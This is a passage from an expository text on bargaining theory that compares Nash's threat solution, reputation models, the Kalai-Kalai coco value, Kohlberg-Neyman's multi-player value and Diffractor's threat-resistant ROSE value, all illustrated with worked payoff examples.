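A difficulty arises in the last stage of Nash's model. If the talks fail, a player may have to do something that hurts both sides, and by then the threat no longer serves any purpose. Narahari takes an example from Roger Myerson's textbook:

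| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Top | (10, 0) | (−5, 1) |
| Player 1 plays Bottom | (0, −5) | (0, 10) |

The largest joint payoff is 10. Player 2 does better with Right whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best reply is Bottom, so the payoffs without bargaining would be 0 and 10. In the difference game, however, player 1 prefers Top, because −5 − 1 = −6 is better than 0 − 10 = −10. With δ = −6, the agreement gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 8, which is 2 less than player 2 would get without bargaining. In effect, player 1 receives 2 for not playing Top, which would lower its own payoff by 5 and player 2's by 9.

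If player 2 refuses to pay, player 1 has no reason to play Top, because it would lose 5 by doing so and could get 0 from Bottom. A player 2 who sees this should refuse to pay. Selten's subgame perfection makes this objection precise by requiring a theory of rational play to recommend an equilibrium in every situation that could arise in the game, including after the talks have failed.

Nash was aware of the problem. He wrote in 1953 that the threatening player must "be compelled to carry out his threat", since the player would not generally want to do so. Van Damme describes the model as relying on an umpire who enforces commitments as well as contracts. The theory is consistent under this assumption, but it applies only where something enforces both. Narahari adds that each player must commit to a single plan and carry it out no matter whose refusal ended the talks, and that a breakdown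 must be very unlikely.

### Reputation instead of an umpire

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) obtains Nash's result without assuming that an umpire enforces the threats. In its model, the players keep playing the underlying game while they negotiate, and they receive its payoffs in every round. At any time they can sign an enforceable contract that fixes their payoffs from then on. A threat is an action, such as a strike, that a player takes during the talks and stops when the other side accepts its terms. In a survey of bargaining models, Houba and Bolt define threats in a similarly broad way, as all the actions available to negotiators outside the negotiating room.

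If both players are certain to be rational, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium of this game. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small chance that each player is stubborn and follows a fixed rule. For example, each player's rule might be to demand its payoff from Nash's theory, accept nothing less, and play Nash's optimal threat until the other side gives in. Rational players imitate stubborn ones, and a war of attrition follows. In the basic version, where stubborn players never vary their behaviour, a player who softens reveals that it is rational, which amounts to accepting the other side's offer. A rational player therefore has a reason to continue with an action that hurts it.

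Myerson's game shows why Nash's threats do well in such a contest. Suppose player 1 demands 2 and plays Top, while player 2 demands 9 and plays Right. While they wait, player 1 gets −5 and player 2 gets 1. Player 2 could accept 8 now, so it loses 7 per unit of time by waiting, and it gains only 1 if player 1 gives in. Player 2 is therefore willing to wait only if player 1 gives in at a rate of 7r, where r is the interest rate. Player 1 loses 6 by waiting, so by the same reasoning player 2 has to give in at a rate of 6r.

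Each player's reputation for stubbornness grows at the rate at which a rational player in its position would give in. Player 1's reputation therefore grows faster. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, so player 2 must give in at the start with some probability to make up the difference. If each player has a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn once they have taken up their positions, this probability is about 86%. At one in a billion, it is about 95%.

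A greedier demand would weaken player 1. If it demanded 5 against player 2's demand of 8, its reputation would grow more slowly than player 2's, and it would probably have to give in. A milder action during the talks would also fail. If player 1 played Bottom, player 2 would earn 10 while waiting and would have no reason to accept 8.

Abreu and Pearce prove that, as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, both players' equilibrium payoffs approach those in Nash's theory. This holds even if stubborn players follow complicated rules that change over time and respond to the other player. The proof requires that contracts be enforceable and that stubborn players announce their rule at the start. Wolitzky (2011) relaxes the second requirement, so players may not be able to tell different stubborn types apart at first. For any initial beliefs about these types, Wolitzky constructs modified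 beliefs, with the same total chance of stubbornness, under which almost every efficient division that respects the players' guarantees can be an equilibrium. Reputation therefore supports Nash's threats only under some beliefs about how stubborn players behave.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, developed a suggestion that Nash had made but not pursued about how to choose among the equilibria of the two-stage game. They then applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-time negotiation.

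### Using only credible fallbacks

Instead of explaining how players could commit to threats, a theorist can allow only the fallbacks that players would really choose. Narahari compares the results for Myerson's game:

| Disagreement point | Where it comes from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, 1) | Nash's optimal threats | (2, 8) |
| (0, 10) | The equilibrium without bargaining | (0, 10) |
| (0, 1) | Each player's maximin value | (4.5, 5.5) |

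Narahari considers the equilibrium appropriate when the players cannot commit to anything until a disagreement occurs. Maximin values suit players who can each commit to two plans, defending themselves if they rejected the last offer and attacking if the other player did. Player 1 does best under this assumption because it can threaten Top without having to play it after its own refusal.

Requiring threats to be credible does not always leave only one possible fallback. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) studied players who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1 per period. After each rejection, the players play a separate game that determines their payoffs for that period. They cannot sign contracts about their moves in this game, so every move must be in the player's interest, given what will follow.

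Busch and Wen compared two versions in which this separate game is a prisoner's dilemma. In both, the players get 0.4 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. In the first version, a player who cooperates alone gets −0.2 and the other gets 0.6. This version has many equilibria, including one in which player 1 cooperates alone whenever player 2 has rejected an offer, and player 2 compensates player 1 for the loss in the next proposal. Player 2 then does so well while waiting that player 1's share falls to about 0.3 if both are very patient, compared with about 0.5 if neither ever cooperates after a rejection. In the second version, a player who cooperates alone gets −1.1 and the other gets 0.9. Compensation is never worthwhile, because the cooperator loses more than the other player gains. The players always agree immediately, on nearly equal shares if they are patient.

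With three or more players, groups can make threats too. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every set of players chooses a joint threat. When utility is transferable, two axioms lead to a unique settlement closely related to the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. Ray and Vohra (2024) require group threats to be internally consistent. A coalition's threat must solve the same kind of bargaining problem among its own members, who can in turn face threats from smaller coalitions within it.

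## The cooperative-competitive value

When two players can pay each other, the division that results from Nash's chosen threats depends on the largest joint payoff, σ, and the value, δ, of a zero-sum game over the difference in payoffs. Kalai and Kalai reach the same division without a threat stage by splitting the game into two simpler games. They call this division the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

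### One game as the sum of two

Two kinds of game have an obvious solution. In a team game, both players always get the same payoff, so they should pick whatever gives them the most. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem fixes what each player can expect. Any two-player game with payoffs in money is the sum of one game of each kind:

U1 = (U1 + U2)/2 + (U1 − U2)/2

U2 = (U1 + U2)/2 − (U1 − U2)/2

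Both players share the first term, which is the team game. The second term is an amount that player 1 wins from player 2. The coco value adds the best outcome of the team game to the minimax value of the zero-sum game. For the two hot-dog sellers, the split looks like this:

| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Team game: each gets | Zero-sum game: seller 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 80 | 40 |
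| Airport | Beach | 220 | 20 |
| Beach | Airport | 340 | 260 |
| Beach | Beach | 200 | 100 |

The best team outcome is 340 each. In the zero-sum game both sellers go to the beach, and seller 1 wins 100. The coco value is therefore (340, 340) + (100, −100) = (440, 240), the same result as under Nash's threats. The sellers play only the team game and use the zero-sum game just to set the payment between them.

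The cooperative-competitive value is the division that the solutions of Nash, Raiffa and Selten all give. Since payments make the choice among bargaining rules irrelevant, only the disagreement point is open to dispute, and all three solutions derive it from the players' threats.

Neither player can do better by refusing the deal if the other would then play its best strategy from the zero-sum game. A player's payoff is half the sum of both payoffs plus half its lead over the other player's payoff. The sum can never exceed σ, and against that strategy the lead cannot exceed the player's minimax value.

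### Why the axioms leave only this value

Kalai and Kalai also derive the coco value from five axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The players' shares add up to the largest joint payoff.
- **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell of the table adds the same constant to that player's share.
- **Payoff dominance.** If one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell, that player's share is at least as large as the other's.
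- **Redundancy of mixed strategies.** Listing a lottery over existing actions as a separate action changes nothing.
- **Action monotonicity.** A player never gets less because it gained an extra available action.

Payoff dominance compares one player's dollars directly with the other's, so the axioms make sense only when money is a common unit.

In *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, Kalai and Kalai (2010) prove that no other value satisfies the axioms. The hot-dog sellers illustrate the proof. Subtracting 440 from all of seller 1's payoffs and 240 from all of seller 2's makes the largest total 0. By shift invariance, it is then enough to show that both sellers get 0.

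Now suppose that, after choosing their locations, the sellers can both consent to raise their payoffs to the largest total, sharing the increase equally. If both chose the beach, for example, consent takes them from (−140, −140) to (0, 0). This option does not change either seller's share. If seller 1 lost the ability to consent, the original game would remain, with some duplicate actions for seller 2. By monotonicity, seller 1 therefore gets at least as much with the option as without it, and the same is true of seller 2. But the largest total is 0 either way, so neither can get more.

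Finally, by monotonicity, limiting seller 1 to going to the beach and consenting cannot raise seller 1's share. Seller 2 can then bring about only (160, −160), (−140, −140) or (0, 0). Seller 1 does at least as well as seller 2 in each case, so payoff dominance gives seller 1 at least half of the total, which is 0. (Ties don't affect this, because a tiny shift in payoffs turns them into a lead.) Seller 1 must therefore get at least 0 in the full game as well. The same argument with seller 2 limited to the beach and consent gives seller 2 at least 0. The shares add up to 0, so both are 0.

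In other games, a player's best threat may be a lottery. The redundancy axiom then allows the proof to treat that lottery as a single action and remove the player's other actions.

### When one side knows more

The split also works when the players have private information. In another version of the hot-dog example, seller 1 earns 20 cents per customer and has a perfect weather forecast. Seller 2 earns $2 per customer and knows only that the chance of sun is 10%. The airport always has 80 customers, while the beach has 155 when it is sunny and 30 when it is cloudy. Without an agreement, seller 1 would expect to earn $10.30 and seller 2 would expect to earn $88. If seller 1 shared the forecast, they could send seller 2 to the beach on sunny days and seller 1 there on cloudy days, with the other seller at the airport, and expect to earn $182 in total.

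Both sellers' best strategy in the zero-sum game is to go to the airport whatever the weather, which leaves seller 1 with 72 dollars less than seller 2. The coco value is therefore 91 − 36 = 55 dollars for seller 1 and 127 dollars for seller 2. Kalai and Kalai add a sixth axiom for such games, that having less information never raises a player's share.

The sellers also need a reason to tell the truth. Suppose they agree, before the forecast arrives, to split their income equally, with seller 1 also paying seller 2 a fixed 36 dollars. Each gains from anything that raises the total, so seller 1 has no reason to lie about the weather. This works only if both can see what they earned. If the players already hold their information when they join, Kalai and Kalai's scheme also requires them to find out afterwards what every other choice would have earned.

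These are strong requirements. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, in general, no procedure can ensure that a buyer and a seller with private valuations trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Kalai and Kalai avoid this result by assuming that the valuations eventually become known.

A simple test can sometimes replace this knowledge. Two wrestlers compete for 1,000 dollars and will share a 500-dollar bonus if they put on a good show instead of fighting in earnest. The coco value gives each wrestler 250 dollars plus 1,000 dollars times their probability of winning a real fight, but they may disagree about that probability. They can agree to wrestle in private first, put on the show, and then give 1,250 dollars to the winner of the private match and 250 to the loser.

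### More than two players

Lloyd Shapley's original solution for games with many players, from 1953, starts from the total that each group can guarantee its members. This ignores how much a threat hurts the group that makes it. Suppose that player 2 has no choices and player 1 chooses between Up, which gives both players 1, and Down, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 nothing. Player 1 can guarantee 1 and player 2 can guarantee 0, so Shapley's method divides the total of 2 into 1.5 and 0.5. If Down instead costs player 1 $100, the guarantees and the division stay the same. The coco value changes from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), because Down no longer leaves player 1 ahead of player 2.

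John Harsanyi proposed in 1963 to measure each group's position by the difference between its own payoff and everyone else's. Roger Myerson took a similar approach in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978). Kohlberg and Neyman found both procedures complex and replaced them with a short formula in *Cooperative strategic games* (2021).

For any group S, let δ(S) be the largest lead over everyone else that S can guarantee when its members act as one player and the others act as one player against them. For the group of all n players, δ is the largest joint payoff. The value of player i is

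γi = (δi,1 + δi,2 + … + δi,n) / n,

where δi,k is the average of δ(S) over all groups of k players that include i. Equivalently, the players join a group in random order, and each gets the expected lead of the group at the moment of joining. With two players, this is the coco value.

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that this is the only formula that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency carries over from the two-player case, and three more axioms adapt Shapley's. Players in identical positions get the same amount, a player with no influence and no stake gets nothing, and the value of two unrelated games played together is the sum of their values. Under the new axiom, balanced threats, every player gets 0 if no group can guarantee a lead over the rest and the largest joint payoff is 0.

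Kohlberg and Neyman apply the formula to a regulator who can approve or block a set of projects. Suppose approval gives each of three builders a payoff of 1, and the regulator's own payoff is always 0.

| The regulator's group | Best policy for the group | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | Block | 0 |
| With one builder | Block | 0 |
| With two builders | Approve | 1 |
| With all three | Approve | 3 |

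The average of these leads is 1, so the regulator gets 1 of the 3 available and each builder keeps 2/3. As the number of builders grows, the regulator's share approaches a quarter. If the builders need approval from two regulators, the regulators together take about 42% of the total, but if either one's approval is enough, they together take a twelfth. A regulator who can grant one licence to one of nine equally profitable projects takes 90% of its profit, because the applicants are interchangeable.

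In the example with three builders, the regulator never earns more than a builder, yet the regulator's value is higher. Payoff dominance therefore fails with more than two players. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier version of the paper, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) attribute the failure to a player's ability to play opponents off against one another. They show that Kalai and Kalai's other four axioms still hold.

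The formula also covers games with private information, which members of a group share with each other. In one example, firm 1 earns 4 if it uses the same technology as firm 2 and the market favours that technology. Firm 3 makes no decisions but knows which technology the market will favour. The values for firms 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 1. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge as firm 3, the two informed firms get only 1/3 each and firm 2 gets 4/3. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the coco value to games in which several players face a series of changing situations.

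### A button that nobody presses

In a variant of the hot-dog example, seller 2 has a button that destroys 200 dollars of seller 1's income and costs nothing to press. The button cannot increase what the two can earn together, so σ stays at 680. In the game over the difference in payoffs, seller 2 always presses it, which lowers seller 1's lead by 200 in every cell. Both sellers still choose the beach in that game, and δ falls from 200 to 0. The coco value therefore moves from (440, 240) to (340, 340). When they cooperate, the sellers still go to their usual places and nobody presses the button, but seller 1 receives 100 dollars less.

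A costless button that destroys an amount D is worth D/2 to its owner, however large D is. A button that destroys 1,000 dollars would leave seller 1 with −60, so seller 1 would hand over its entire income of 600 plus another 60. The guarantee that each player gets at least its maximin value does not prevent this, because the button lowers seller 1's maximin value to −700.

If pressing the button also costs seller 2 an amount c, the button is worth (D − c)/2 when D exceeds c, and nothing otherwise. The value thus accounts for costly threats. In the regulator's case with many builders, Kohlberg and Neyman find that the regulator's share of the total falls from a quarter to a sixteenth if blocking exposes it to an expected punishment of half the lost output.

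Now suppose that either seller can buy a 200-dollar button for 50 dollars. A seller who buys one gains 100 dollars from the division whether or not the other has one, so each has a reason to buy. If both buy, the buttons cancel out and each seller has wasted 50 dollars. The incentive resembles the one in the arms models, except that the buttons have no use outside the division.

The proof from the five axioms shows why the button helps seller 2. Suppose first that seller 2 can only go to the beach and that the button always fires. If seller 1 goes to the airport, it gets 40 dollars and seller 2 gets 200. If seller 1 goes to the beach, each gets 100. Seller 2 does at least as well as seller 1 in both cases, so payoff dominance gives seller 2 at least half of the 680 dollars that the sellers could earn by consent. By action monotonicity, restoring seller 2's other actions, including the choice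 not to fire the button, cannot lower its share, so seller 2 still gets at least 340 dollars.

It may be reasonable for seller 1 to pay a lot when seller 2 cannot stop the button from firing. Monotonicity extends that payment to cases where seller 2 could simply leave the button alone. Anyone who thinks seller 1 should ignore the button has to reject at least one axiom, and monotonicity is the natural candidate. But in Kohlberg and Neyman's system, monotonicity follows from the other five axioms, so a critic has to reject one of those. The most likely choice is balanced threats, because it judges the players' positions entirely by hypothetical fights.

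### Whether an extra option should ever hurt

Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity on the grounds that an arbiter can only find the best joint plan if the players reveal everything they can do, and players who expect to lose by revealing an option will hide it. Their example is a lawn that two neighbours share. If only one of them waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. If both or neither water it, nobody gains. The coco value gives each of them 3, so the one who waters receives a payment of 2 from the other.

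Now neighbour 2 reports a broken sprinkler. Neighbour 1 would water the lawn anyway, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. If the arbiter awarded 1 to neighbour 1 and 5 to neighbour 2, the person who cannot help would get more than the person who can. Each neighbour would also have a reason to smash their own sprinkler first. The coco value is still (3, 3) with the sprinkler broken.

The game of Chicken supports the opposite view. Two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 4 and 0. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if they crash, each gets −10. A rule that treats identical drivers alike gives each driver 2. But suppose that driver 1's steering is locked from the start, and not by driver 1's choice. Driver 2 must then either swerve or crash, and a sensible driver swerves. Driver 1 gets 4, which is 2 more than if driver 1 could swerve. Any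 rule that treats identical drivers alike and lets the locked driver keep the 4 therefore violates monotonicity.

The coco value satisfies the axiom by giving the locked driver only 2. In the zero-sum game, driver 2 would go straight and crash, because a crash costs both drivers the same and leaves driver 1 with no lead. Driver 1 in effect transfers a payoff of 2 to driver 2 in return for driver 2 not crashing on purpose.

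Each position creates a bad incentive. Under a rule that violates monotonicity, drivers gain by disabling their own steering and neighbours by breaking their own sprinklers. Under the coco value, everyone gains by acquiring ways to hurt the others. Which is worse depends on what the parties can change before the division. Monotonicity suits an arbiter when people have a fixed set of useful abilities that they might conceal, but it is much less suitable when they can develop weapons.

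Whether the value is used as a forecast or a recommendation also matters. Kohlberg and Neyman use it to estimate how much an official could extract in bribes, so that lawmakers can design penalties to match. That estimate should rise with the official's power to do harm, but an arbiter who applied the same formula as a standard of fairness would order the builders to pay the bribe.

Kalai and Kalai consider another objection to their lawn example. Neighbour 2, with the broken sprinkler, could become unreachable, so that neighbour 1 has nobody to bargain with and waters the lawn for a gain of 1. Kalai and Kalai reply that neighbour 1 could leave first, after giving a gardener irrevocable instructions to water the lawn only if neighbour 2 pays 2 dollars. Neighbour 2 would then do best to pay, and both would get 3. The result depends on who can commit first, which the payoff table does not show.

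## Threat-resistant values: equilibrium fallbacks and ROSE

Under the coco value, seller 2's button is worth 100 dollars because the fallback comes from a hypothetical fight in which each side wants the largest lead over the other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor (2022), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, looked for a fallback that nobody would choose just to hurt the other side. Diffractor gives up action monotonicity, the axiom that an extra option never lowers a player's share. The difficulty is finding a good replacement for the coco value without that axiom.

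### Falling back on an equilibrium

If talks failed, a player who had committed to a destructive act that also hurts itself would wish it had committed to something else. Diffractor first proposes allowing only fallbacks that nobody would regret in this way, meaning each player's part is its best reply to what the others do. The players then move from this fallback to the best joint plan and share the surplus equally.

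A Nash equilibrium meets this requirement, but Diffractor prefers a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow a shared random signal, much as drivers follow a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others obey. Players who can sign a joint plan can presumably share a signal too. Any lottery over correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, while a lottery over Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute.

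The hot-dog sellers' only equilibrium is (300, 100), so an equal split of the surplus gives the same result as the coco value, (440, 240). Suppose seller 2 has the 200-dollar button and pressing it costs a cent. The button is still worth almost 100 dollars under the coco value, but it is worth nothing with an equilibrium fallback, because seller 2 would not press it if talks failed.

If pressing the button is free, however, seller 2 is indifferent between pressing it and not, so either choice is consistent with equilibrium. The fallback can then be anything from (300, 100) to (100, 100), and the agreement anything from (440, 240) to (340, 340).

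The game of Chicken shows how serious a problem multiple equilibria can be. In one equilibrium, the first driver goes straight and gets 4 while the second swerves and gets 0. Another reverses the roles. Both of these reach the largest joint payoff, so there is no surplus left to share. The drivers disagree only about which equilibrium to fall back on, and the rule does not settle that.

Shapley's method is harder to apply in larger groups because it requires knowing what each coalition could earn by itself, which depends on what everyone else does. The others might act as one team, split into several teams or act separately, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose among these possibilities.

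A commenter on the post questioned the basic idea using updateless decision theory, which judges a whole policy by the results of having it. Under that theory, a player has good reason to adopt a policy of going straight after a breakdown if the policy leads to a better deal, even though carrying it out would hurt the player. The commenter also noted that equilibrium fallbacks give players an extra incentive to change their preferences before the talks, so that the equilibrium moves in their favour.

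### When only one side can act

Diffractor then developed the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value. In the simplest case, one player, Bob, chooses what happens, and another, Alice, can only pay him.

Suppose Bob owns an empty lot next to Alice's café. The figures are dollars a day:

| Bob's choice | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Car park | 0 | 40 | 40 |
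| Scrapyard | −50 | 30 | −20 |

The garden gives Alice and Bob the largest combined payoff. Under the coco value, Bob's fallback is the scrapyard, which gives him the largest lead over Alice, and he ends up with 90 dollars to Alice's 10. The ROSE value gives Bob 40 dollars, the most he could earn by choosing for himself alone, and gives Alice the remaining 60. Bob plants the garden, and Alice pays him 30 dollars, or one cent more if he must strictly prefer this to the car park.

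Using the car park as the fallback and splitting the surplus equally would give Alice 30 dollars and Bob 70. This might seem fairer, but the rule is very sensitive to Bob's tastes. If the scrapyard paid Bob 40.01 dollars instead of 30, it would become his favourite option and therefore the fallback, and his share would jump to about 95 dollars. Under the ROSE value, his share would rise by one cent.

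Five axioms lead to the ROSE value in the one-sided case:

- Each player gets at least its maximin value.
- The players' shares add up to the largest joint payoff.
- Listing a copy of an existing action changes nothing.
- Bob never gains by losing an action.
- Costless buttons that destroy utility change nothing (threat resistance).

The proof starts with a different game and turns it into the original one. Suppose Bob can choose only between the garden and a special option that gives Alice 60 and himself 40. Alice gets at least 60 whatever Bob does, and Bob can guarantee himself 40. These guarantees add up to 100, the largest joint payoff, so Alice must get 60 and Bob 40.

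Next, we give Bob buttons that can destroy any amount of Alice's income or his own. By threat resistance, the shares stay the same. Then we add the car park and the scrapyard. Bob could already produce the same payoffs with the buttons. For example, he could match the car park by taking the special option and destroying 60 dollars of Alice's income. Both new actions are therefore copies of actions he already had, so the shares stay the same again.

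Finally, removing the buttons and the special option leaves the original game. Bob has lost actions, so his share cannot be above 40. He can still build a car park, so it cannot be below 40 either. His share is therefore 40, and Alice gets the rest.

### Taking turns to move first

When both players can act, each one's best choice depends on the other's, so Bob has no single best choice for himself unless one of them moves first. Diffractor therefore imagines that one player commits to a strategy and the other responds with whatever is best for itself.

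The assumption about the second player matters because a second player who could commit to a way of responding could reward or punish the first player's choice. The first player could then commit to a way of answering such policies, and so on. In Diffractor's view, each further step leads towards threats of the form "I will hurt you unless you give in", so the ROSE value doesn't let the second player commit to a way of responding. A fair coin decides who goes first.

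Let S1 be the most that player 1 can extract by moving first. For each strategy that player 1 might commit to, it equals

(largest total payoff, given that strategy) − (player 2's largest own payoff, given that strategy),

and S1 is the highest value of this difference. Player 1 can get this much by paying player 2 just enough to choose the reply with the largest total. Player 2 can then offer to move to the best joint plan in the whole game, guarantee player 1 its S1 and keep what remains, σ − S1, where σ is again the largest joint payoff. S2 is the corresponding amount for player 2. Averaging over the two orders gives

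player 1: σ/2 + (S1 − S2)/2

player 2: σ/2 + (S2 − S1)/2.

In Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog game, σ is 680. If seller 1 commits to the beach, the largest total is 680 and seller 2 can earn at most 100, a difference of 580. Committing to the airport gives 440 − 200 = 240, and mixtures do no better than the beach, so S1 = 580. If seller 2 commits to the beach, the largest total is 440 and seller 1 can earn at most 300, a difference of 140. Committing to the airport gives 680 − 600 = 80, so S2 = 140.

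| | Seller 1 gets | Seller 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 moves first | 580 | 100 |
| Seller 2 moves first | 540 | 140 |
| ROSE value | 560 | 120 |
| Coco value | 440 | 240 |

The sellers still go to the beach and the airport, but seller 1 now pays seller 2 only 40 dollars instead of 160.

The button makes no difference. If seller 2 moves first and commits to pressing it, the largest total and seller 1's income from the best reply both fall by 200 dollars, so the difference between them is still 140. If seller 1 moves first, seller 2's own income is the same with or without the button, so S1 is also unchanged. Neither seller would pay 50 dollars for such a button, although both would under the coco value.

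A threat-resistant value can give the weaker party less. Seller 2 earns less than seller 1 in every outcome, and the ROSE value gives it half as much as the coco value does. Seller 2 loses only 20 dollars by moving from the beach to the airport, but the move is worth 300 dollars to seller 1. The coco value gives seller 2 a large part of that benefit, while the ROSE value mostly compensates it for its loss.

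In ROSE, the player who moves second sees the first player's probabilities but not the actual draw. A zero-sum game suggested by Alex Mennen shows why. Alice calls heads, tails or pass, and Bob calls heads or tails. Alice wins 1 if the calls match, loses 1 if they differ and wins 0.5 if she passes. If the second player could see the first player's call, Alice would get 0.5 by moving first and 1 by moving second, an average of 0.75, even though Bob can hold her to 0.5 by tossing a coin. When only the probabilities are visible, the ROSE value is 0.5, and in every zero-sum game it equals the minimax value.

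*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies the same first-mover problem, with a leader who commits both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. With two players, one can find the leader's best commitment quickly by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Doing this twice, with each player leading once, therefore gives the ROSE value.

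### The price of giving up monotonicity

The ROSE value never gives a player more than the highest payoff that player could reach in the game without payments. The coco value exceeds this limit in the hot-dog game, where it gives seller 2 $240 although that seller could earn at most $200 without payments. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example of a regulator who can approve or block projects, the regulator's own payoff is always 0, so the limit makes its ROSE value 0. With three builders, the formula based on hypothetical fights instead gives the regulator a third of the total. The ROSE result is attractive for an arbiter but would be naive as a forecast of bribes.

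Under the ROSE value, people who can greatly help others at no benefit to themselves also get nothing beyond their costs. Kalai and Kalai's lawn with one broken sprinkler is a one-sided game, so the neighbour whose sprinkler works gets only 1 and the other gets 5. If both sprinklers work, each gets 3 by symmetry. A neighbour can therefore gain 2 by secretly breaking their own sprinkler, as Kalai and Kalai feared. The ROSE value also lets the locked driver in Chicken keep the full 4.

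Monotonicity holds only in part. The player who moves first is never worse off for having more actions, because it can ignore the new ones. A player who moves later can be worse off, because others can predict that it will use the new actions.

### More than two players

One seemingly easy way to extend the two-player ROSE value to larger groups is to use it to measure each coalition's worth against everyone else, then apply Shapley's method. Diffractor found that this can give a player less than its maximin value.

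In Diffractor's example, housemates live with a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb counts as a player. If it explodes, it and the housemates all get 0, and if it doesn't, its payoff is −1. Suppose there are two housemates and the intact house is worth 100 dollars to each. The bomb's maximin value is 0, since it can guarantee that payoff by exploding.

When the bomb joins a team of one housemate, that team has to bear the cost of the dollar, which would otherwise fall on the other side, so the bomb's contribution is −1. Its contribution is 0 if it joins first or last. The average over all orders is −1/3, or −0.8 with nine housemates. The bomb can guarantee itself 0, so it has no reason to accept either value. The agreement would collapse and the house would explode.

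The random-order version corrects this by no longer reducing every coalition to one side of a two-player game. All the players line up in a random order and commit one after another. Let V(a, b) be the most that players a through b can secure together at the point when player b has to choose, given the choices of the players before b. If b is the last player, V(a, b) is the largest total payoff for players a through b. Otherwise,

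V(a, b) = max [V(a, b + 1) − V(b + 1, b + 1)],

where the maximum is over player b's strategies. In words, players a through b recruit the next player and pay it what it could have secured for itself. Player 1 gets V(1, 1). Each later player b gets V(1, b) − V(1, b − 1), which is the amount by which b increases what the players before it can secure. (Each of the two terms takes its largest value over the earlier players' strategies.) The ROSE value is the average over all orders.

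In the order housemate 1, bomb, housemate 2, housemate 1 and the bomb can together secure 199 − 100 = 99 dollars if the bomb doesn't explode. The bomb could secure 0 for itself by exploding, so housemate 1 gets 99, the bomb gets 0 and housemate 2 gets the other 100. The bomb gets 0 in every order, and each housemate gets 99.50 dollars on average, so they in effect share the cost of the dollar.

Diffractor proves that, for any number of players, the random-order value guarantees each player at least its maximin value and is unaffected by costless destruction buttons. The shares add up to the largest joint payoff, identical players get the same amount, and a player with no influence and no stake gets nothing. Computing the value may be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that a similar problem, in which three players commit in sequence to mixed strategies and payments, is NP-hard, so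 no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Diffractor suggests sampling some of the orders, but this helps only if each order can be solved quickly.

### Bargaining without payments

If players cannot pay each other, the slope of the frontier at a proposed agreement serves as an exchange rate between their utilities, as in Nash's theory of threats. An agreement is a ROSE point if the ROSE formula, with utilities converted at that rate, yields the same agreement.

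In a pure bargaining problem, both parties must agree on an outcome or get the disagreement point d. A party that moves first can insist on its ideal payoff, the most it can get without pushing the other below d. If m1 and m2 are the ideal payoffs, then S1 = w1m1 and S2 = w2m2, where w1 and w2 are the weights that express the rate of exchange. Putting these into the formula for the ROSE value gives

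w1(m1 − x1) = w2(m2 − x2)

for an agreement (x1, x2). The Nash solution makes the parties' weighted gains over d equal. A ROSE point makes their weighted sacrifices from the ideal payoffs equal. When the weights are equal, this is the equal-sacrifice rule from the arms models, under which both sides spent least on guns if they were similar. The equal-sacrifice rule depends on the arbitrary units of utility. ROSE points don't, because the weights change along with the units.

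On a graph, the tangent to the frontier at the agreement crosses the vertical line at m1 and the horizontal line at m2. The agreement is a ROSE point if it lies halfway between these two crossings.

The disagreement point affects the condition only by limiting what each party could ask for. Take the 100-dollar problem again, and suppose that the parties can divide only the 100 dollars, without paying anything out of their own pockets:

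| Disagreement point | Nash solution | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| (20, 0) | (60, 40) | (60, 40) |
| (0, −20) | (60, 40) | (50, 50) |

Party 1 gains 10 dollars by raising its own fallback to 20, because party 2 can no longer ask for more than 80. Threatening party 2 with 20 dollars' worth of damage gains nothing, because party 1 still cannot ask for more than the whole 100. ROSE points therefore remove the source of the threat problem, which was that worsening the other side's fallback worked as well as improving one's own. If party 2 could also be made to pay from its savings, the threat would work again, because party 1 could demand 120.

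Every ROSE point also gives both parties at least as much as de Clippel's coin toss between two restrained dictators. On the graph, the tangent lies on or above the frontier, which makes its two ends at least as good for both parties as the two dictators' choices. So the point halfway between the ends is at least as good as the coin toss.

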